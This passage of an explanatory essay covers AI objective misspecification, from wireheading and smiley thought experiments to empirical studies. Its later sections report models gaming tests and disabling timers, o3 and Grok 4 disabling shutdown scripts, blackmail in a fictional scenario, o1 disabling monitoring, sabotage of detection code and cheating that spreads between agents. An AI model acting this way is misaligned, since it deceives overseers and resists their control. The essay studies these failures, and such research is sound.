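|---|---|---|
| Make people smile | Jokes and good company | Paralysing their faces in a smile |
| Make people smile without interfering with their facial muscles | Jokes and good company | Stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make people happy | Good lives | Electrodes in their pleasure centres |
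| Satisfy people's desires | A world that suits them | Rewiring them to desire only to lie on the ground |
| Minimise human suffering | Medicine and peace | Killing everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy the programmers with the code | Better code | Rewiring the programmers |

### Why each repair leaves another route

Designers can try to repair such an objective in two ways. The first is to forbid a particular method, as Bostrom's designers do when they forbid interference with facial muscles. The machine's goal is still to produce smiles, so it uses the next easiest method, and the designers have to anticipate every method in advance. The second is to ban all interference with people's brains. This wouldn't be much better, because everything that affects people, including jokes, drugs and advertisements, affects their brains. The ban would have to state which kinds of influence are acceptable,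 which is close to the problem the designers were trying to avoid.

The designers can also change the target. Happiness is nearer to what people want than smiles are, and fulfilled desires may be nearer still. But smiles, pleasure, desires and feelings of approval are all states of a human body. If the whole objective is to produce such a state, the machine can always act on the body directly and leave the rest of the world as it is. An objective about the outside world, such as feeding every child, can't be met that way. But as with the paperclip maximiser, the machine then has no reason to protect whatever its designers forgot to mention.

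Besides taking fewer resources, rewiring people may score better than any utopia could. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a person's preferences are often inconsistent, so no possible world would satisfy all of them. Different people's preferences also conflict. If two runners both want to win the same race, a machine can satisfy at most one of them by arranging the world, but it can satisfy both by changing their desires so that they want to rest instead.

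Loosemore finds it odd that the machine in the last row of the table, which has to check with the programmers before it acts, rewires their brains before asking them. Whether it would do so depends on how the designers build in the check. If the machine must complete the check before any action, it would have to ask before rewiring a programmer, since that is an action too. Yudkowsky, however, was describing a machine that gets a higher score the more satisfied the programmers are, so their approval is one more quantity for it to raise. Loosemore's question does show that a fixed procedure is safer than a score, although the machine would still choose how to phrase its question to the programmers.

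### People who say they are content

Whereas the paperclip maximiser kills people as a side effect, a machine that wireheads them does harm by achieving its objective. It doesn't need their land or the atoms in their bodies, and it has a reason to keep them alive, since a dead brain feels no pleasure. But it only has to preserve whatever its objective counts as a person, which might be just a brain in a jar.

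The objective also sounds kind. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody would tell a superintelligence to make paperclips doesn't apply here, because people have seriously proposed that machines should pursue human happiness. The scenario also relies less on the orthogonality thesis, since the brilliant machine's goal is a slightly simplified version of a common human one rather than something alien.

The victims may not complain, and would report being very satisfied if given a questionnaire. That undermines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of regularly revising the objective. Someone who has lost their freedom to a paperclip factory would add freedom to the objective, but someone whose brain a machine has altered to be content in a jar would have nothing to add.

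Such reports can still be informative. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can move little more than an eye. In a survey that Berridge and Kringelbach describe, 72 per cent of those who responded said they were moderately happy, and only 7 per cent wished for euthanasia. Outsiders would probably have guessed otherwise, wrongly. The patients' reports deserve belief because nobody had adjusted their brains to produce those answers. A machine whose score depends on what people say can raise it by altering their brains or by frightening them. In Williamson's story, the inventor says he is happy because he has had surgery, and the main character says so because he is afraid of it.

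### Would it be so bad?

Whether the people in the jars have lost anything depends on whether pleasure is all that matters. The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), an imaginary experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with reality. Someone who feels bliss while lying on the ground has even less than Nozick's users, who at least believe they have friends.

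A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, can question what the refusals show. People may refuse because they suspect that the machine would break down, worry about the family they would leave behind, or prefer the life they know. If they were told that their present life is the simulation and that an unfamiliar life awaits them outside it, many would hesitate to unplug. This suggests that contact with reality is only part of what people protect when they refuse the machine, though it doesn't make them hedonists.

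Yampolskiy reports two further arguments for wireheading. The first is that people object to addicts partly because somebody else has to do the work, and that objection disappears if machines can supply nearly unlimited wealth. The second, from an anonymous writer he quotes, is that wireheads might be more active and productive than other people, since pleasure and motivation are closely linked. The patients are poor evidence for this because, although they were very strongly motivated, it was mostly to press the button. Berridge and Kringelbach mention a different idea of bliss, liking without wanting, which fits the people in jars rather well, since they enjoy everything without pursuing anything.

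A consistent hedonist would hardly count successful human wireheading as a specification failure, but might object that it was inefficient. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a machine that maximises pleasure in general to fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible, because these would yield more pleasure than human beings. Most people would reject both outcomes, and a hedonist could not show that they were mistaken merely by pointing out how happy they would be afterwards. At the least, a machine that imposed permanent bliss on everybody would settle a question on which people disagree and leave nobody able to reopen it.

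### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky goes much further, arguing that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one can make the whole future worthless. The IEET essay quotes his comparison with a telephone number, in which dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to Yudkowsky. A species that shared every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity replaying its best experience. His other examples are futures without contact with reality, as in the experience machine, and futures without consciousness.

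The comparison assumes that values multiply, like food and water in the earlier example, so a zero for one makes the total zero. If ten equally important values add up instead, getting nine of them right achieves nine tenths of the total value. Some losses probably do remove all the value. Without consciousness, for example, it is hard to see what the other nine would be worth. The loss of boredom is a less convincing example, because a future that repeated the same delight would still contain it.

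The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, looks for a general argument behind the examples. The best he finds is that a slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one over the options people normally consider, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the two may be unrelated. The outcome it ranks highest would then be no better, by the right utility function, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also reports the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small error.

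Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument proves too much. Some of his friends think that a universe full of bliss, or a life in an experience machine, would be fine. If any slight difference in values is ruinous under strong optimisation, these friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximiser, and nearly all people are as dangerous to each other. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, agree with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, about most everyday questions. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for endless bliss and negative utilitarians for an empty universe. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that many humans would do far better with such power than a paperclip maximiser, which would mean that some errors in values are survivable.

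Human wireheading seems to lie between the extremes. In ordinary circumstances, happiness and a good life go together closely enough that happiness is a reasonable aim, but a strong optimiser would separate the two, as the argument predicts. Still, if the machine has produced liking and not merely wanting, the outcome contains pleasure, and anyone who gives pleasure some weight should prefer the jars to the paperclips.

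### Learning preferences that the machine can change

Since nobody can write down everything people value, designers might have the machine learn it from what people choose or what they say, but neither of these obvious sources is reliable. If the machine relied on choices, B-19's thousand presses would be strong evidence that he valued the electrode most. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes cocaine addicts who worked for doses too small to produce any feeling. What people say can also be misleading. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice the switch and readily explained their choice. One said he liked her smile, although he had picked a woman with a solemn face.

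Even if the machine overcomes all this and learns exactly what each person wants, it still has to decide which of their wants to count, because it can change them. Imagine that it serves a woman who wants to write a good novel. It can help her, with a 60 per cent chance of success, or it can alter her brain so that she wants only to sit in the garden, and let her do that. If its utility is the satisfaction of whatever she wants at the end, helping scores 0.6 and altering her scores 1. Perfect knowledge of her preferences only makes the alteration easier to plan. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that an advanced AI must not fulfil people's values "by changing our values". Persuasion could also change them, more slowly than surgery, and chatbots that flatter their users may already be a mild case.

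The natural repair is to count only what she wants now, which removes the machine's reason to alter her but gives it a reason to stop her wishes from changing. Altering her now scores 0, because it produces no novel. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she will lose interest and take up painting, helping her scores only 0.42. The machine could restore this to 0.6 by making sure she never loses interest, perhaps by keeping her away from painters.

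People often want their own desires to change, so a rule against ever changing them would be wrong too. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who craves cake and wishes she didn't. A machine that removed the craving at her request would be helping her. Perhaps, then, the machine should make only the changes that a person approves beforehand. This would protect the novelist from suddenly being made to prefer the garden, but not from a series of small steps. She might agree to worry less about reviews, then to enjoy her afternoons off a little more, and each time she would be deciding with desires that the previous step had altered.

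Muehlhauser and Helm suggest aiming for what people would want if they knew more, had more of the desires they wish to have, and had acquired them in ways they approve of. A craving implanted by a machine would presumably fail this test. But they admit that nobody knows which procedure would work out these wishes, whose wishes should go into it, or how far the results would agree. Until someone can answer those questions, the machine needs another reason to leave people as they are. Yampolskiy observes that if nothing outside people's values counts, changing people to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit people. Nearly everyone strongly prefers changing the world, but the machine could alter that preference too.

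## Whether a superintelligence would know what we meant

The most common objection to both scenarios is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world could not misread a simple request. People easily see that nobody who orders paperclips wants the Earth made into them, and that hardly anyone who asks for happiness has electrodes in mind, so the objection holds that a superintelligence should see this too. Language models have made the objection look stronger because they usually interpret requests sensibly.

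### The galaxy and the smiley

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard's plan for a superintelligence that would get its values from a built-in recogniser of human happiness, arguing that it could fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) accused him of caring more about drama than truth. Hibbard wrote that even simple neural networks could learn to tell smileys from faces, and that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make the same distinction.

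Yudkowsky answered by email that nobody gives the AI its code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." Even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same examples, could make the same mistake. By the time anyone noticed it, the smileys would far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

The contradiction disappears if one part of the machine predicts what will happen and another scores the predictions. The first part can correctly predict that smileys will feel nothing and that the programmers will be horrified, but the machine will still make smileys if the second part gives them the same score as smiling people. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, so his own design allows an AI to combine a highly capable planner with a crude recogniser.

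When Yudkowsky insisted that the problem affected this kind of learning in general, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only specific examples, such as primitive neural networks. Hibbard was right that a better recogniser would make fewer mistakes, but a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest, including designs that score highly by mistake. If a recogniser wrongly accepts one design in a billion, a machine that considers a trillion designs will find about a thousand that the recogniser wrongly accepts.

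By 2004 Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the recogniser would keep learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. This change matters because people could go on correcting the machine as it grew more powerful, though Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. But their corrections would help only while the machine still recognised them as people and had not found a way to manufacture their agreement.

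### The literal genie

In stories, wishes often go wrong because a genie follows the words and ignores the meaning. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a similar failure in an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The device has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English. Its user is in a wheelchair and can't rescue his mother from a burning building, so he identifies her to the device with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The request is met when the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

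The device also has a Regret Button and makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. A burning beam crushes him before he can reach the button. If he rules out explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because any value the user leaves out may matter.

In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejects some readers' interpretation of the essay as a prediction that AI would be unable to understand human values. He says the essay is about how complicated human values are, and so about how much designers must get a machine to value, not what it can understand or predict. The story supports him, since the Outcome Pump understands nothing. But for the same reason, the story can't show that a machine that did understand the wish would behave the same way.

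### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, took up Hibbard's side in 2014 and tried to show that the contradiction lies deeper than a faulty recogniser. Loosemore argues as follows:

1. The scenarios presuppose one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements, reasons from them by rules, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility.
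2. People who tell the scenarios also assume that such a machine never doubts a conclusion once it has reached it. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
3. A superintelligence would know that it is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short for lack of time.
4. Suppose its programmers tell it that its plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip comes from a design error. A machine that knows it makes errors should take the protest seriously. The scenario works only if it replies "I don't care."
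5. A machine that knew it was fallible and acted as if it were infallible would be incoherent, so it would probably redesign itself to remove the conflict.

In the longer version of his essay, Loosemore also argues that a machine able to ignore such a glaring inconsistency would presumably have ignored others as it developed, and so would never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore offers a different design, "swarm relaxation", in which very many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single goal statement controls the result. A plan to wire up everyone's brain might satisfy the constraint about pleasure, but it would conflict with a great many others about consent, freedom, family and ordinary life. He observes that nobody has built a logical AI with general intelligence, but that people, of whom there were about seven billion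 when he wrote, are swarm relaxation systems.

### Two kinds of error

Loosemore treats a mistaken belief and a badly chosen goal as the same kind of error. A machine that ignored evidence about chemistry would be bad at chemistry, so it is fair to doubt that it could conquer anything. But a machine can ignore complaints about its goal without becoming worse at anything it is trying to do. People know that a taste for sugar evolved because sugar supplied energy, yet they drink diet cola without feeling they have made a mistake.

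Suppose the machine's utility is the amount of pleasure in the world, and the electrode plan would add 100 units. If the programmers protest that they meant something else, the machine can believe them and still value the plan at 100, because its utility function doesn't depend on what they meant.

Now suppose that its utility is whatever the programmers meant by "happiness". It assigns a 90 per cent probability to their having meant pleasure, which would make the plan worth 100, and 10 per cent to their having meant good lives, which would make it worth minus 500. The expected utility is 90 minus 50, or 40, so the machine goes ahead. If the protest raises the second probability to 99 per cent, the expected utility falls to minus 494 and the machine stops. It behaves as Loosemore expects because its goal refers to the programmers' intentions, and knowing that it was fallible would not have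 been enough to stop it.

Designers could try to build the second machine, but in a passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky warns that programmers can get the code for "Do What I Mean" wrong as well. The machine needs some definition of what they meant, and it will follow that definition even if it is wrong.

Loosemore's alternative design has a similar gap. Having many weak constraints prevents any one of them from taking over, but someone or something still has to supply the right ones. If the constraints were all about stationery, the system could still be devoted to paperclips. Humans, the existing examples of this design, get most of their constraints from biology and upbringing, neither of which a machine would share automatically.

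Loosemore's argument that the disasters are not inevitable is stronger. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* notes that developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, and that they could rank efficiency well below other considerations. Loosemore rejects the objection that programmers might not make such a repair, because the original claim was that even engineers who tried would fail. A critic replied that the scenarios are only illustrations and that nobody can guard against every failure by thinking up exotic disasters in advance. Both have a point. A design may still be unsafe after one repair, but a story in which the engineers omit an obvious repair doesn't show that engineers who tried would fail.

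### Understanding without being moved

Bostrom accepts the main premise of the objection. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that the IEET essay quotes, he says that the AI may well understand that people did not mean electrodes. But its final goal is to make them happy, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might even study their intentions to pretend to share them until it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

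The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI takeovers, also separates intelligence from goals. *Superintelligence 12* quotes his remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker means that a clever machine need not want to rule the world, but the same reasoning implies that it need not want to do what its makers had in mind.

Danaher objects in the IEET essay that assumptions about this kind of pretence have "significant epistemic costs". He is right, because if a machine could be pretending, no amount of good behaviour would be strong evidence that it was safe. People would need other evidence, such as from inspecting the machine's internal workings or testing it when it believed nobody was watching.

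The dispute becomes clearer if one asks three questions about any particular system:

- Can it represent what people intended?
- Does that intention motivate it?
- Did training make its understanding of the intention control its motivation?

Hibbard and Loosemore have good reason to expect a superintelligence to understand what we meant. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right that this understanding wouldn't automatically motivate it to do what we meant. Neither side's argument settles whether training can make it want to, because that depends on how people build the machine.

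### Goals in plain English

In the smiley story, the machine gets its goal while it is still too simple to understand what its makers want. Language models, by contrast, learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to be helpful. Designers can therefore refer to human intentions in a way that nobody could with a smile detector. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay from October 2023, argues that researchers at MIRI should probably conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought.

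Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that people can give a language agent its goals in ordinary language. A language agent is a program that repeatedly consults a language model and keeps its goals, memories and plans in a file of ordinary sentences. In one experiment, a simulated villager named Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the other villagers to vote for him, though nobody had written a function that assigned points for canvassing.

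Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to the standard examples of faulty rewards. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it flipped the brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would tell a language agent to put the red bricks on top of the blue ones. A language agent told to win a boat race would likewise have no reason to circle a lagoon collecting points. People could also read a language agent's plans, because they are in English, and stop a dangerous one.

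They estimate that language agents should lower the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned general AI by about a factor of ten. This estimate is rough, since their two worked examples both start from Carlsmith's figure of roughly 10 per cent but give 0.05 per cent and 1.9 per cent, depending on how they interpret a "very substantial" reduction.

A plain-English goal avoids one kind of misspecification, but developers still use rewards to train the model that reads it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe a system, trained on human approval, that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to succeed. They also note that language models trained on approval tend to tell users what they want to hear. The training objective may therefore be misspecified even when the instruction is not.

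They also consider whether the underlying model might have goals of its own and slip them into the agent's plans. They think this unlikely because the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent, and any long-term scheme would have to be stored in a memory file that people can read. The first reason is much weaker now that developers train models specifically to act as agents, but the second still has some force.

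### Asking a model about tumours

Thorstad tested the objection on a model. He started from an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence must cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives "efficiently, not to create unnecessary harm".

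The exchange shows that GPT-4o can represent the intention behind a badly worded goal. It also shows that a sentence in a prompt doesn't work like a utility function, because Thorstad specified a single aim and the model weighed it against others he hadn't mentioned. This counts against the crudest version of the story, in which the AI takes every word literally.

The model's response is much weaker evidence about motivation. Thorstad proposed the atrocity himself, so the model only had to recognise it as one. It had no laboratory, no patients and no score to improve, so agreeing would have gained it nothing. In Russell's example, the cruelty produces a faster cure. A better test would be to give a model a real task, let it find an unintended shortcut that improves its score, and ask whether it knew that the shortcut was unintended.

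### Models that know and do it anyway

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled a step the timer relied on, so that its program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and every answer was "no".

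The boat in the lagoon couldn't have answered that question, because it had no concept of a race. Misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation for o3's behaviour. METR tried four additional instructions on another task, with 20 attempts for each, and found that telling o3 to solve the task as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference. When told that the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 attempts.

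There are other possible explanations. METR reports that on some tasks o3 reliably judged its shortcuts to be acceptable, and that it may have treated the tests as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small follow-up, gives this some support. There, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer instructions again didn't help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced this to three. So the user's intention had some influence on o3, though how much depended heavily on how the user presented the task.

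More recent models show the same gap. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build statistical models from tables of data with planted shortcuts. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up typical answers for each one instead of learning to predict them. This raised its public score but was useless on a hidden test with new users. A separate AI judge examined the runs in which both main judges had found cheating. Six agents showed awareness of what they were doing in at least 88 per cent of these runs, while the seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in nearly half of its 34. Awareness did not always mean disapproval, since DeepSeek V4 Pro usually presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

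In half of the runs, agents were told only to get a good score, so an agent that used the shortcut was arguably following its instructions. The other half included an explicit warning against such shortcuts, but the warning lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Its effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points.

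Prasad and colleagues also had some agents judge whether each experiment was valid as they recorded it, and briefly justify their judgement. These agents cheated in 56.3 per cent of runs, against 55.6 per cent for the others, so having to assess the method did not make them more likely to choose an honest one. Loosemore's machine, by contrast, would presumably have stopped once it had identified the problem.

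*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports examples of reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In these traces, models acknowledged the rules of a game, dismissed the legitimate moves and then broke the rules. Once a model had cheated in a run, it almost always cheated again. The traces are selected examples, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what produces its behaviour, but the repeated cheating is hard to attribute to chance.

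None of this amounts to the feigned obedience of Bostrom's machine. METR found that o3 described its shortcuts openly, both in its reasoning and in its output. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured patterns of activity associated with three concepts in a model during training. The pattern for "shortcut" rose closely with the rate of cheating, while those for deception and for awareness of being evaluated were much more weakly related to it. That suggests opportunism more than a plan to mislead anyone.

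### Connecting the two in training

METR attributes o3's behaviour to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward, as cheating often does. METR's tests probably resemble the exercises that train models to get high scores more than the conversations that train them to follow a user's wishes. If so, one part of o3's training taught it what users want and another taught it to pursue scores. It could then give Thorstad's kind of answer in conversation but take the shortcut when given a task.

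Models can recognise many unintended shortcuts, so developers could train against cheating by having one model monitor another's work and lower the reward when it finds any. METR expects this to help somewhat, but warns that it would still reward cheating the monitor misses. It also cites evidence that heavy training of this kind has led models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. The monitor's judgement is a proxy for what people want, so a model that understands people well may also be good at predicting what the monitor will overlook. METR would prefer developers to use the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fix them, which removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model to hide it.

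## What present AI systems do with flawed objectives

A monitor's verdict is subject to Goodhart's law, like any other proxy. Researchers have measured the resulting decline in reliability most carefully in reward models, the neural networks that stand in for human judges when developers train a chatbot. A reward model learns from many comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

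### When a higher score means worse work

To trace the decline in answer quality, researchers need to know how good each answer is, and asking people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell.

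They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the range of answers has moved from what the original model would have written. The gold score R starts at zero and fits these formulas:

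- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its flaws reduce that gain. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, where d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 10 answers then has a gold score of 0.90, and the best of 100 has 1.18. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. It would return to zero at about 200 billion answers.

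With these numbers, a developer who stopped at 100 answers would lose very little. But Gao and colleagues knew where the peak was only because they had the gold score, and a developer with only the proxy would see its score keep improving past that point.

Gao and colleagues also worked out that if the proxy's errors were ordinary random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. The fall they observed therefore suggests a more systematic fault, such as a kind of answer that the proxy consistently overrates. Yudkowsky saw the same weakness, on a much larger scale, in Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces.

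Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) exploited the proxy's flaws no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both models' results peaked after training had moved them about the same distance from their starting points. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable system will always exploit the same proxy more, although both models were very small by present standards.

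The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the length of answers, a plausible cause, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. These experiments show that this stage exists, but the loss they measured was in the quality of some answers, with no sign of the unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

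### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Reward models are approximate by design, but an exact test can also reward the wrong thing. METR caught o3 cheating in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. The rates probably differ partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks, so they depend on the tests as much as on the model.

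*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real exercises that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to scores. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. Further training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation but not in agentic tasks.

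Nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage, so the model wasn't simply doing what its objective specified. A mistake in the objective (outer misalignment) seems to have produced a broader change in the model, which is closer to inner misalignment. The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. It went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared, which suggests it had learned to associate forbidden cheating with bad conduct in general. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose the exercises, so the study shows that reward hacking can have these effects, but not how often it does.

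### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and can read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

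| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7 per cent |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34 per cent |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents still cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and any cheat, accepted or not, gives the agent working code for a test that can't be passed without cheating. The difference between the last two rows supports the first explanation, and the last row supports the second.

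Agents cheated more often when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw no earlier work, and so had no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence and 4 of 68 when not. An agent given both this sentence and the rule against cheating has two conflicting objectives, and some of what looks like misconduct may be a guess about which one its employers mean.

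Not every model responded the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The habit also seems to have carried over only weakly from one agent to another. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 per cent did.

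Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11 to 30 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent were cheating, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

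AI agents at Google DeepMind began cheating without a planted cheater among them. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off an unproved statement as a trivially true one. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents looking there for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had solved 37 problems honestly and then faked solutions to the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents audited the fakes, warned their peers or filed complaints, but had no way to stop the fraud.

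Agents that find a cheat may already have been looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about an incident among OpenAI's agents, which probably found the message board with the cheats only if they were already exploring how to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid decided what each agent saw.

### Survival and resources for a small goal

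These agents pursued only a passing mark, but the paperclip argument also predicts that a machine with a trivial goal will try to stay switched on and acquire resources. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews one test that closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot example. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had models work through a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. Without an instruction to comply, o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to "allow yourself to be shut down", it still rewrote or disabled it in 7.

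Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued in 2025 that this interference with shutdown might reflect conflicting instructions more than a goal of survival, a criticism that *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. A model that has to finish the problems but also faces shutdown must decide which matters more to the user. This explanation fits the drop from 79 to 7 well, but it fits Grok 4's behaviour less well. In October 2025, Palisade made clear that accepting shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time.

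Other tests put models under much heavier pressure. Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down that day and was having an affair. Several tried to blackmail the executive. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, and they had seen no similar behaviour in real use. Chin also describes tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when it was instructed to pursue its goal strongly, and in less than 1 per cent when it was not.

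Recent Claude models score at or near zero on the blackmail test, partly because Anthropic trained against this kind of behaviour. A good result may therefore be weak evidence of how the models would behave in situations that nobody has thought to test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four other failures in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

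*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks for testing whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown. The paper reported signs that they are. In one case, a model that was asked to make money turned to copying itself.

The tasks have little to do with paperclips, though, and some strongly steer the model towards a particular answer. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt. The prompt invites it to describe steps that "humans may not immediately notice" and asks whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that proposes a subtle approach may only be following the prompt.

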